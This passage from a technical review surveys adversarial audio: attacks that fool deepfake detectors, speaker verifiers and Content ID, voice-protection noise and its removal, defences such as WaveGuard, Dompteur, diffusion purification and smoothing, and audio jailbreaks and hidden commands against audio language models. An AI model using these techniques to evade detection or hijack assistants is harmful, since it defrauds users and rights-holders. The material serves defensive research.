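| With filters updated to fool the detector | 13.1% | 27.8% |
| With crafted additive noise | 11.5% | 44.9% |

Random filters hardly helped because an attacker picks the filter that works best against the detector. Training on crafted noise, a common defence, appears to have made the detector more vulnerable to filters. Updated filters helped somewhat, but the detector was still wrong more than a quarter of the time under attack, and its accuracy on unaltered speech fell.

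In a smaller follow-up, a simpler change to how the final network was chosen worked about as well. Developers save copies of a network during training and keep the one that performs best on test data. When Alavi chose the copy using fakes from unfamiliar synthesisers, including some filtered fakes, the standard detector had an EER of 18.3% under attack. The detector trained on updated filters had an EER of 19.5% under attack, and its error rate on unaltered speech was twice the standard detector's.

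To pass a complete login, a cloned voice must fool both the detector and the verifier. Kamel and colleagues altered the quiet parts of cloned speech, using the systems' answers to improve the alterations. With clones of 40 speakers, 66.5% to 100% of attempts passed both checks, depending on which detector and verifier were combined. The rate was lowest with the most resistant detector, because changes strong enough to fool it also damaged the imitation of the victim's voice. The attack also passed Azure's verification 98% of the time. That rate is far higher than FakeBob's, but the two aren't directly comparable because FakeBob disguised a stranger's voice, while Kamel and colleagues started with a clone of the victim's. They report no success rate for the unaltered clones, so it is unclear how much the alterations helped fool the verifiers. The detectors were also older designs than the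 best entries in ASVspoof 5.

### Music fingerprints

The method behind Shazam, a service that names songs from short clips, looks for peaks in a song's spectrogram. These are points that are louder than everything near them in time and frequency. The method combines pairs of peaks into short codes, each made of two frequencies and the time between them. These codes are the song's fingerprint. To identify a clip, the service looks up the clip's codes in a database and checks whether many of them match one song in the right order.

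Peaks survive most accidental noise, which seldom rises above the loudest parts of a song. But an attacker can design noise to remove them, because a peak disappears as soon as a neighbouring point becomes slightly louder. Pairing the peaks increases the damage, since displacing half of them at random leaves only about a quarter of the pairs intact.

In *Adversarial attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2019), Saadatpanah and colleagues rebuilt a simple version of this method as a neural network. Fourier analysis and the search for the loudest point in a neighbourhood can both be written as standard network operations, so the network has a gradient. An attacker can use the gradient to compute a perturbation that removes the original peaks while people still easily recognise the song.

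Commercial services keep their methods secret, so the researchers designed the perturbation to transfer from one system to another. When the perturbation was strong enough, their altered music got past both AudioTag, a music recognition service, and Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material.

This favours the uploader over the owner of the music. An uploader controls every sample of the file, does not have to play it through a loudspeaker, and only needs the match to fail. The service cannot compensate by accepting much weaker matches, because it would then wrongly claim many original recordings. But the tests are from 2019 and do not show how Content ID would respond to the same music now.

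### Noise that protects a voice

A speaker can use the same kind of perturbation to make their own recordings harder to clone. Many cloning programs extract a speaker vector from a short sample and then synthesise any text in the voice that the vector describes. If *E* is the part of the program that computes the vector, a protective perturbation moves the vector as far as possible from the speaker's own:

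$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(x)\big)\quad\text{such that people notice little change}$$

Here *d* is the distance between two vectors. Listeners still hear the right person in the protected recording, but the cloning program produces a different voice. AntiFake, a protection tool from 2023, works this way. The speaker does not know which program a cloner will use, so the perturbation has to transfer to other programs, just as an attack on an unknown verifier must.

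Other cloners fine-tune a synthesiser on a person's recordings instead of extracting one vector. *SafeSpeech* (2025) also targets this method. It uses a stand-in synthesiser to search for a perturbation that minimises two quantities, one of them based on the mel spectrogram, while limiting how audible the perturbation is. Minimising the synthesiser's error protects the voice because training works by correcting errors. If the error on the altered recordings is already small, the synthesiser learns little about the real voice from them.

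*SafeSpeech* reports that the tool computes a perturbation for a speaker in about 10.6 seconds and that the protection survives attempts to remove it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about protective perturbations in general. In *De-AntiFake*, they tested existing ones against cloners who first purify the recordings, processing them to remove the added noise.

Existing purification methods removed much of the protection, but they left distortions in the features that cloning programs use, and these still made the clones worse. Fan and colleagues added a step after purification that uses the sequence of phonemes in the recording as a guide to bring the sound closer to clean speech. Their method defeated the protection more effectively than earlier purification methods.

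These results favour the cloner, mainly because the speaker has to act first. A speaker chooses the perturbation when publishing a recording and can't update copies that other people have already saved, so a cloner can keep a copy until a better purification method appears. Protection may still deter someone who feeds a recording straight into a cloning program. But if the cloner purifies the recording first, the speaker can count only on whatever distortion remains, and a somewhat worse clone may still deceive a listener.

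## Defences and how they have held up

The purification methods that remove protective noise from a voice recording can also remove an attacker's perturbation from a command. In both cases, whoever acts first is at a disadvantage. An attacker can study an installed defence and account for it when computing the next perturbation. Success against older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks.

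An early detector compared the transcript of part of a recording, such as its first half, with the matching part of the full transcript. The two are roughly the same for normal speech, but they often differ for adversarial audio, because a perturbation tuned to the whole recording often fails on part of it. The detector did well when its designers tested it against attackers with partial knowledge. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) recounts that other researchers then fooled it every time, with very little extra noise, by including cuts of several lengths in their search for a perturbation.

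### Changing the sound before recognition

WaveGuard also looks for inconsistency, but it alters the sound instead of cutting it. The software transcribes a recording *x*, transforms it with a function *g*, transcribes the result, and raises an alarm if the two transcripts *C* differ too much:

$$d\big(C(x),\,C(g(x))\big)>t$$

Here *d* is the share of characters that differ, and *t* is the alarm threshold. In one test, a recogniser transcribed an adversarial recording as "hey google". After four of five transformations, it output the original sentence, "this is no place for you", and after the fifth, it output "but it is no place for you". Transcripts of ordinary recordings usually changed much less.

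Three of the transformations are crude. One rounds each sample to 6 bits, another lowers the sampling rate to 6,000 samples a second and interpolates back to 16,000, and a third weakens low and high frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. One keeps only the energy in 80 mel bands and estimates a new waveform from it. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), models each 25-millisecond stretch as a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through that filter.

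Against attacks not designed to evade WaveGuard, all five correctly classified 95% to 100% of recordings when the attack was targeted, and 83% to 92% when it was an untargeted universal perturbation. Universal perturbations are harder to catch because they garble the original words without replacing them, so the two transcripts have more in common.

Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own defence on DeepSpeech. They searched for recordings that produced the target sentence *τ* both before and after the transformation:

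$$\min_\delta\; c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\ell(x+\delta,\tau)+\ell(g(x+\delta),\tau)\quad\text{such that}\quad\max_i|\delta_i|<\epsilon$$

The table shows how loud the perturbations were and how often the detector still classified recordings correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

| Transformation | Perturbation's peak relative to the speech | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 50% |
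| Rounding to 6 bits | −36.7 dB | 50% |
| Resampling | −32.7 dB | 50% |
| Mel bands | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| LPC | −29.4 dB | 86% |
| Mel bands | −23.5 dB | 84% |
| LPC | −23.5 dB | 72.5% |
| LPC | −16.7 dB | 50% |
| Mel bands | −15.1 dB | 50% |

The attacker needed almost no extra noise to get past filtering. Defeating the mel version completely took a perturbation with a peak about 30 times as high as the one that fooled an unprotected DeepSpeech. Hussain and colleagues explain that these last two transformations keep mainly what matters for hearing speech, so a perturbation has to change the speech itself to survive them. But they tried one search method on 100 clips, and a better search might succeed with less noise.

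WaveGuard needs no retraining, but it has to transcribe everything twice. False alarms also matter, since ordinary commands vastly outnumber attacks. The mel version caught the most attacks when Hussain and colleagues allowed very few false alarms. The method has worked poorly on audio language models. Chen and colleagues found that its transformations did little better than guessing against AudioHijack.

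Compression alone is an unreliable defence. CodecAttack survived Opus and MP3 most of the time, while AAC-LC stopped it on one model but not on another. Fan and colleagues go further and call filtering, compression and smoothing easy to use but ineffective, which is too sweeping given the mel results.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used one to clean recordings before a classifier processes them. Their defence, AudioPure, first adds random noise *z* to the recording:

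$$x'=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\;z$$

If *a* is 0.99, the recording keeps 99.5% of its amplitude and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. This noise is meant to drown out the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes noise step by step until the audio resembles clean speech, and the classifier labels the result.

Many earlier defences seemed strong only because attackers could not compute useful gradients through them. Wu and colleagues tested the purifier AudioPure against an adaptive attack that used the full gradient through every purification step. Its accuracy on attacked clips was still up to 20 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training. The clips were single spoken commands, which are much easier to restore than sentences because the classifier has only a few words to choose from. A later method, WavePurifier, extends the idea to longer speech.

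The added noise must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the information that the next program needs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that purification can make speech easier to recognise while removing the traces that a detector uses to identify a fake. A bank that purified every call to improve speech recognition could therefore weaken its deepfake detector.

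*Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) reports that purification cut the success rates of attacks on a voice-cloning program from 99.53% and 100% to 0.39% and 2.34%. Purification also made ordinary speech sound less like its speaker, and the damage grew quickly with the number of steps. The researchers therefore added a detector so that only suspicious recordings are purified. It caught every attack of the kinds it was trained on, but the researchers left unfamiliar attacks for later work. Purification can also hinder people trying to strip protective noise. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026), it left distortions that made the speaker harder to identify.

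### Dompteur

Most defences try to make attacks fail. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accept that some will succeed and try to make those audible to people. Their system removes sounds that people cannot hear and trains the Kaldi recogniser on what remains, so an attacker can no longer use those sounds.

The software compares the sound *S* in each time frame *n* and frequency band *k* with the masking threshold *H*:

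$$T(n,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+m\\ S(n,k) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The margin *m* sets how much the filter removes. At 0 dB, it removes only what the hearing model classifies as inaudible. At 12 dB, it also removes faint sounds that people could hear. A second filter then removes everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz.

An ordinary recogniser uses inaudible sound. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave an unmodified Kaldi speech with the inaudible sound filtered out, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Dompteur with a margin of 0 dB had nearly the same error rate on filtered speech (6.10%) as on unfiltered speech (6.33%).

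The adaptive attack included both filters in the gradient computation and targeted the phrase "send secret financial report" on 50 clips of about five seconds. Each attack was run at four step sizes, and the least noisy success was kept. The signal-to-noise ratios are averages over short segments and cover only successful attacks.

| Recogniser | Errors on ordinary speech | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
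|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack hidden by masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 7.83% | none | – |

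Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 dB. They report that Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise, the difference between the first row and the 12 dB row. The average in the 12 dB row comes from only two successful attacks, in which the perturbation had about 36 times the energy of the speech, so nobody could mistake the result for a clean recording.

When Dompteur removed only inaudible sound, at a margin of 0 dB, all 50 attacks still succeeded with just 2.4 dB more noise than the unmasked attack on Kaldi needed. An attack restricted to masked sounds never worked against Dompteur, as intended, but most of the protection came from also removing faint audible sounds. At the recommended margin, accuracy was only about 1.5 percentage points lower than with unmodified Kaldi.

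The carrier also matters. At 12 dB, five of 50 attacks hidden in birdsong and three of 50 hidden in music succeeded. The successful music recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.9 dB, so the music was still slightly stronger than the perturbation. The search may also have missed some successful attacks, because the attacker's gradient is zero for any component the filter removes and so doesn't show that making the component louder would help.

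In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the quality of recordings from 0 to 100. For each of six clips of speech, music or birdsong, they compared the original, an attack on Kaldi, attacks on three versions of Dompteur, and a deliberately noisy copy. Differences between the versions explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. These figures include the original and the noisy copy, whose ratings should differ regardless of Dompteur. The ratings support the claim that listeners can hear the perturbations, but the test did not measure whether someone without the original would become suspicious. Hearing the noise also does not reveal the hidden command. Eisenhofer and colleagues say a goal for future work is to make the perturbations understandable to people.

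### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training exposes the recogniser to attacks while it learns. At each step, the developer computes perturbations that make the current model do badly, then adjusts the parameters θ so that it does better on them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *y* is the correct transcript. This method has withstood adaptive attacks better than most, but it takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary speech. It can also leave a model vulnerable to unfamiliar kinds of change. Alavi found that training a deepfake detector on crafted noise made it more vulnerable to filters.

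Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser such as Whisper and keep the resulting model private. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues show that this secrecy gives little protection against untargeted attacks. They computed perturbations on public models, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio at 27 dB or higher, and tested them on private versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Perturbations still transferred to models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

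One defence trains the private model on perturbations computed against the public model, because an attacker with access only to the public model has to start there. It also penalises the private model when a perturbation moves its internal representation of a recording away from the public model's representation of the clean version. A complete version of the defence reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8%.

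An adaptive attacker can train a substitute model with the same procedure on other data, then use it to build the perturbation. The first two parts of the defence gave only limited protection against this attack. Nafez and colleagues therefore added perturbations based on the gradients of both the public and the private model. This helped considerably but somewhat weakened the defence against the simpler attack. None of this addresses targeted commands, which already transfer poorly between models.

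### What a certificate guarantees

Testing can show that known attacks fail, but someone may find a better one. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The software makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many votes. If at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, no perturbation smaller than this radius can change the outcome:

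$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. The guarantee holds for every perturbation within the radius, however the attacker finds it, apart from a small, chosen probability of error in estimating *p*.

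Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) applied this to spoken keywords and everyday sounds in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, using 10,000 noisy copies of each recording. If all 10,000 votes agree, *p* is at least 0.9993, and noise of 0.02 gives a radius of about 0.064. This matches their median radius for keywords, so the noise level and the number of copies limited the radius for a typical clip, not disagreement among the votes.

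At that radius, the certified perturbations were 66 dB below the keywords. A targeted attack on an undefended DeepSpeech 2 needed a perturbation 27 dB below the signal, which is nearly 90 times the relative amplitude. Across all the waveform settings, the median guarantees covered only perturbations 66 to 91 dB below the signal.

The radius is also a poor measure of what people notice. A change under a loud vowel counts the same as a change in a silent gap. Making a recording 1% louder, which nobody would notice, puts the altered version at 40 dB, far outside the certified range. A radius also means different things for clips of different lengths. With the least noise, both collections had a median radius of 0.008, which corresponded to 84 dB for one-second keywords and 91 dB for five-second sounds. Park and colleagues attributed this gap to the signals' different energies. Since they had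 normalised the clips to the same average loudness, the difference in length would account for the gap.

Some systems add the noise to the mel features instead of the waveform. In one test on everyday sounds, this certified 68.4% of clips, compared with 65.5% for noise added to the waveform. The higher figure is for changes to the features, so it does not mean better protection against altered recordings.

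### The cost in word errors

Voting on whole transcripts is impractical for a speech recogniser. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically gave 100 different transcripts. They instead made 16 noisy copies of each recording and used a program that aligns the transcripts and votes on each word. They also either trained DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech or removed some of the noise before recognition.

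Their targeted attack averaged gradients over 16 runs to account for the random noise. They set no loudness limit and searched for the faintest perturbation that worked.

| Defence | Errors on ordinary speech | Signal-to-noise ratio the attack needed | Errors relative to the target sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB | 0% |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB | 3% |
| Less noise, with retraining | 11% | 14 dB | 8% |
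| Less noise, without retraining | 17% | 10 dB | 4% |
| More noise, with retraining | 14% | 8 dB | 6% |
| More noise, without retraining | 31% | 5 dB | 6% |

Smoothing forced the attacker to use a louder attack but didn't stop it, and the result came close to the target sentence every time. With more noise and retraining, the attacker needed about nine times the amplitude, and the recogniser made six more errors per 100 words. MP3 compression did surprisingly well against this targeted attack and added one error per 100 words, but it was much weaker against untargeted attacks. With MP3, an untargeted attack at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB made every word wrong, while the smoothed recognisers withstood louder attacks, down to 10 or 15 dB.

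These results are measured, but Olivier and Raj also prove a guarantee for transcripts. If the word error rate on noisy copies stays below some limit with probability *p*, it will stay below that limit more than half the time for any perturbation within the radius. Computing *p* requires running the recogniser thousands of times per recording, which they considered impractical for large models.

### Defences for audio language models

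Defences for audio language models have had less demanding tests. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds that most of these defences adapt methods made for text or images, and calls for testing them with adaptive attacks on the sound itself.

*SARSteer* (2025) describes a defence that steers a model's internal activity towards refusing harmful requests. In tests on Kimi-Audio with 50 attempts each, it reduced the success rate of one jailbreak from 58% to 10% and of another from 14% to 6%, the latter a difference of only four successes. The paper calls these attacks adaptive, but as described they are text jailbreaks read aloud by a synthetic voice, and neither attack's search takes the defence into account.

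Refusal training may not stop a hidden command, because a request to read a calendar or send an email is harmless when it comes from the user. The model has to determine who gave the command. Chen and colleagues' attention-based detector does not depend on the request being harmful, but an adaptive attack weakened it considerably.

### Checking the speaker and limiting the action

A filter after the microphone comes too late to stop ultrasonic commands, because distortion in the microphone has already turned them into audible-frequency signals that the recogniser transcribes correctly. The device has to block ultrasound before it reaches the microphone, use parts that distort less, or look for traces of the distortion in the recording. Comparing the signals from several microphones can reveal a narrow laser beam but may miss a loudspeaker that reaches all of them.

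A liveness check looks for evidence that a person is speaking, rather than a loudspeaker playing a recording. It can ask the speaker to repeat an unpredictable phrase, which stops a recording made in advance but not software that can say any phrase in a cloned voice. Checks based on acoustic traces, such as breath on the microphone, have the same problem as deepfake detectors, because an attacker who knows the traces can try to imitate them.

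Speaker matching would have stopped the television presenter's words from ordering dollhouses if the devices had applied it to the whole command and not just the wake phrase. But matching fails when an attacker hides a perturbation in the user's own speech, because the voice is the user's. Strict defences can also block legitimate requests, as Liu and colleagues' defence against a second voice did in many cases.

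A deployer can more safely rely on limits that don't depend on interpreting the sound. An assistant that summarises recordings does not need permission to send email. If it also has to read a calendar, the software can keep it from contacting new addresses. A successful attack may still produce a false summary, but it cannot send the calendar to a stranger.

Software can require confirmation outside the audio for actions such as making a payment or unlocking a door. A spoken "yes" is weak protection because the attacker's recording can include it. A screen that shows the recipient and amount gives the user a chance to notice the fraud, if the software takes those details from the actual command and not from the model's description of it. A PIN helps only if the device limits wrong guesses, which the smart lock in Sugawara and colleagues' tests did not.

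Defences that force attacks to be louder, such as Dompteur, are most useful where someone is listening. A person in the room may notice the added noise, but nobody may ever play a voicemail that software transcribes, and a smart speaker may be in an empty house. In those cases, adversarial training or a mel-based check can still make an attack harder. When the transcript itself matters, as in a medical record or court proceedings, restricting the software's permissions does not help, and someone has to check the important passages against the recording.

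## Sounds computed to make people mishear

A sound that fools a machine seldom fools a human listener, so a person can check a transcript against the recording. *SirenAttack* (2019) tested its attack on single spoken words. Listeners recognised the original word in 92% of altered clips and 93.5% of unaltered ones, and they never heard the word the attacker had chosen. Researchers have studied how machine and human hearing differ, and whether other computed sounds could fool people.

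### Model metamers

Two stimuli are metamers if they differ physically but produce the same response at some stage of a sensory system, so that an observer can't tell them apart. For instance, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. A model metamer is a sound or image that produces the same response inside a neural network as a natural one.

In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), Feather, Durango and colleagues made model metamers of speech and images and asked people to identify them. In a larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used two networks trained to recognise 793 spoken words. Each network first computes a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram based on the filters of the cochlea, and then processes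 it in stages.

To make a metamer, the software records the responses *A*(*x*) of one stage to a real speech clip *x*. It then starts from white noise and searches for a sound *x*′ that produces the same responses:

$$\min_{x'}\;\frac{\lVert A(x')-A(x)\rVert}{\lVert A(x)\rVert}$$

The search follows the gradient for 24,000 small steps, much like an attack on a recogniser, but the result does not have to sound like the original clip. Later stages receive only the matched stage's output, so they also respond the same way, and the network outputs the same word. Feather and colleagues discarded any metamer for which the network output a different word, or whose responses matched the original's no better than those of randomly paired clips matched each other.

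Twenty listeners then heard two-second clips and picked the word spoken in the middle of each clip from the list of 793. They did well on metamers from early stages, which closely resemble the original speech. They did much worse on metamers from late stages, which sound like noise, although the network still recognised them. By those stages, the network is insensitive to differences that people need to hear the word.

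Other networks also had trouble recognising metamers generated from a network's late stages. The problem was smaller for sounds than for images, perhaps because all the auditory networks began with the same model of the cochlea. Across 144 stages of the auditory networks, other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people recognised most often. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, not a general difference between machines and people.

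Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise. It helped more when the perturbations altered the cochleagram than when they altered the waveform, and random perturbations of the same size did not help as much. Even so, many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable. Among the adversarially trained networks, the ones that resisted attacks best did not clearly have the most recognisable metamers.

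### Why machine attacks pass people by

A late-stage metamer sounds different from the original to people but produces the same response in the network. An adversarial example has the opposite effect, changing the network's output while sounding nearly the same to people. Feather and colleagues point out that a network can resist adversarial examples and still have metamers that people can't recognise. Metamers therefore do not directly explain why people are unaffected by most perturbations.

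They do support the explanation that each network groups sounds in its own way, and that an attacker who follows its gradient tends to exploit its peculiarities. People don't share those peculiarities, so they would hear at most some added noise. In a test with 25 listeners in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, only 6% of answers described recordings from the full attack as clean. The listeners could still transcribe the original speech and hardly ever heard any of the target words.

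The same explanation could account for why targeted attacks transfer poorly between recognisers. It also suggests that a perturbation that fools many different networks is more likely to affect people, because it can't depend on the quirks of a single network.

People may have peculiarities of their own. Nobody can compute metamers for a person, because the search needs a system's parameters and internal responses. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition doesn't require such peculiarities, because changes in training and design greatly reduced them in networks. People could therefore be free of them, but the network results don't prove it.

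### Laurel and Yanny

People can hear different words in the same ordinary-sounding recording. In May 2018, a clip of a man saying "laurel" attracted wide attention because about half the people who played it heard "yanny", and both groups were confident. *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* explains that the clip's higher frequencies fit "yanny" better, while its lower frequencies fit "laurel". Which word people hear depends on how sensitive they are to each range.

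*Beyond Laurel/Yanny* (Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant, 2021) explains that almost everyone has a boundary between hearing "laurel" and hearing "yanny", and that the clip happens to lie close to it. Weakening some frequencies or slowing the clip slightly makes a listener switch from one word to the other, with hardly any range in between where the sound is unclear. The switching point varies a little from person to person, so two people can hear different words in the same recording without hearing speech in fundamentally different ways.

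A sound played beforehand can also affect what people hear. Chandra and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hans Rutger Bosker used a specially prepared recording to control which word people heard in the clip that followed, though that clip could already be heard as either of two words.

### Lip movements that change a word

What people see can change what they hear, even when the sound is clear. In the McGurk effect, described in 1976, people who are played the sound "baa" with a video of someone mouthing "vaa" can hear "vaa" or "gaa". The effect persists even when people know about it, but its strength varies between people and languages.

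Psychologists usually study a few striking examples of such illusions. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, instead asked how much of everyday speech can produce them. They left the sound unaltered and replaced the video with one of the same speaker saying something slightly different. First they paired the sounds of single vowels and consonants with mismatched lip movements and had ten people report what they heard. Vowels were hard to make people mishear, but the video could change how ten consonants sounded. For example, a "b" paired with the lip movements of a "w" could sound like "v", "f" or "p".

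They then drew 200 words from the 10,000 most common in a collection of novels, with frequent words more likely to be chosen. They expected to be able to change a consonant in 147 of these. Twenty new participants watched false videos for half of the words and listened to the other half without video, playing each clip up to three times. They misidentified 10.0% of words from sound alone and 24.8% with the false video. For 17% of the original 200 words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30% (apparently percentage points). Only about ten people watched each video, so the results for individual words are rough.

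The test with whole sentences had many more participants and a better comparison. Guan and Valiant sampled sentences of four to eight words from *Little Women* and chose 32 they expected to be easy to disrupt. About 1,200 people recruited online each watched three original and three false videos once and wrote down what the speaker said. They got 13.4% of the sentences wrong with the original video and 32.8% with the false one. People who heard the sentence correctly despite a false video were about twice as unsure of their answer.

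In 23 sentences, the false video raised the error rate by more than 10%. Guan and Valiant report this as 11.5% of their sample, which implies a sample of 200 sentences, but elsewhere they give the sample as 300, which would make it 7.7%. Either figure could be too low for the novel as a whole, because they made videos only for sentences that looked promising. All the videos also used the same speaker, and the effect varies by speaker.

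The method gives little control over what people mishear. One viewer heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates", and another heard it as "I can't hear saints". "I'll tell you some day" became "I'll tell you Sunday" for one person and "I'll tell you something" for another. In attacks on machines, these would be called successful untargeted attacks. An attacker could partly predict which words would be vulnerable, since a simple statistical model based on the position of each consonant predicted the effect with a correlation of 0.57 for new words, though only 0.33 for sentences.

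Guan and Valiant say their illusions are not strictly the human equivalent of adversarial examples. An adversarial recording is very close to an ordinary one that the machine gets right, while a video with the wrong lip movements is unlike anything people normally encounter. People also have good reason to be influenced by lip movements, which are usually a reliable guide to speech.

The researchers still see a security risk. Someone who controlled a screen near the audience of a public announcement might obscure or alter what people heard without changing the sound. But the researchers did not build a system that could turn an announcement into a suitable video, and the audience would have to look at the screen. They suggest that people who write important announcements could choose words that are harder to disrupt.

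### A search for words with two readings

Guan and Valiant also looked for more clips like "laurel". They examined 5,000 synthesised words, selected 50 with a similar balance of high and low frequencies, then weakened some frequencies and slowed the clips. They tried the five most promising on 15 people. For "worlds", five people heard the original word, four heard something like "yikes", and six heard "nights" or "lights".

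Chandra and colleagues searched systematically for what they call polyperceivable clips, in which different listeners hear clearly different words. They could not test every word on people, so they chose candidates using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reduced the 90,000 numbers in a one-second clip's spectrogram to 512, which they treated as a rough description of how the clip sounds.

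They then slowed each clip gradually to 60% of its original speed and followed its position on the map:

$$S(c)=\frac{\displaystyle\int_{0.6}^{1}\Big\lVert\frac{d}{dr}E(c,r)\Big\rVert\,dr}{\lVert E(c,0.6)-E(c,1)\rVert}$$

*E*(*c*, *r*) is the position of clip *c* at speed *r*. The top of the fraction is the length of the path, and the bottom is the straight-line distance between its ends. A path that runs 3 units, then 4 at a right angle, is 7 units long and ends 5 units from its start, so it scores 1.4. A straight path of any length scores 1. Chandra and colleagues expected clips with winding paths to change more as they slowed down, perhaps passing through the region of another word.

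The candidates were the 10,000 most common English words in 16 synthetic voices. The software picked 200 clips at random, weighted towards high scores, so that a clip with a score of 40 was about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with 30. In the first round, 574 native speakers of English in the United States wrote down what they heard when the clips were played at three speeds. Chandra and colleagues listened to the clips themselves, read the answers and kept the 11 most promising. They tested these again together with 18 others, including "laurel" and Guan and Valiant's five words.

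The table shows some of the results. The first percentage in each cell is the share of answers close to the original word, and the second is the share close to the alternative.

| Original word | Alternative | 90% speed | 75% speed | 60% speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| settle | civil | 65% / 32% | 25% / 64% | 33% / 48% |
| claimed | framed, friend | 58% / 33% | 34% / 52% | 11% / 43% |
| thrilling | flowing, throwing | 63% / 34% | 47% / 50% | 33% / 58% |
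| bologna | morning | 26% / 3% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 77% |
| thumb | femme, firm | 66% / 6% | 74% / 10% | 79% / 12% |

At 75% speed, "thrilling" split listeners almost as evenly as the original "laurel" clip. "Thumb" is a much weaker example, since most people heard it correctly at every speed. Some other pairs on the list, such as "leg" and "lake", differ by little more than a vowel, so mishearing one as the other is less surprising.

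From the 11 clips, Chandra and colleagues estimate that more than 2% of common English words can be made polyperceivable. This figure corrects for their preference for high scores, without which they would have expected to find only about four such words among 200. They call the estimate conservative because they chose clips by hand and may have missed some.

The 2% estimate is good evidence that "laurel" was not a freak case, but not that 2% of the words in a normal conversation are ambiguous. A word counts as ambiguous if listeners divide over it in just one of the 16 voices at one of the reduced speeds. The clips are isolated words, without the context that usually settles what someone said, and a recording slowed by software does not sound like a person talking slowly. The estimate also depends on 11 clips, and Chandra and colleagues give no margin of error.

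### Perturbations computed for machines and shown to people

These searches found sounds that people already hear in different ways. A closer equivalent of an adversarial example would be a small perturbation, computed against neural networks, that pushes people towards a particular answer. Researchers have demonstrated such perturbations for images.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed each image perturbation to fool ten neural networks at once. The researchers added a first layer to each network that blurred the image as the eye does, so that the perturbation could not depend on details people wouldn't see. Thirty-eight participants saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by patterns of random visual noise, and then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

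People made more mistakes when a picture contained a perturbation meant to suggest the wrong answer than when the same perturbation was upside down. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane with a perturbation meant to suggest "dog". They chose the targeted animal or vegetable more often than chance in all three groups of images, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

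The perturbations were large enough to notice, and people with unlimited time generally still saw the right object. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. The faintest changed each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 255. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Their choices agreed with the networks' outputs about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance.

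The effect is reliable but small. People only had to say which version of the picture was slightly more cat-like, not mistake the object in it for a cat. The results show that people and networks are both somewhat sensitive to the same faint patterns, but the patterns are far more likely to change a network's answer.

### The missing test for sound

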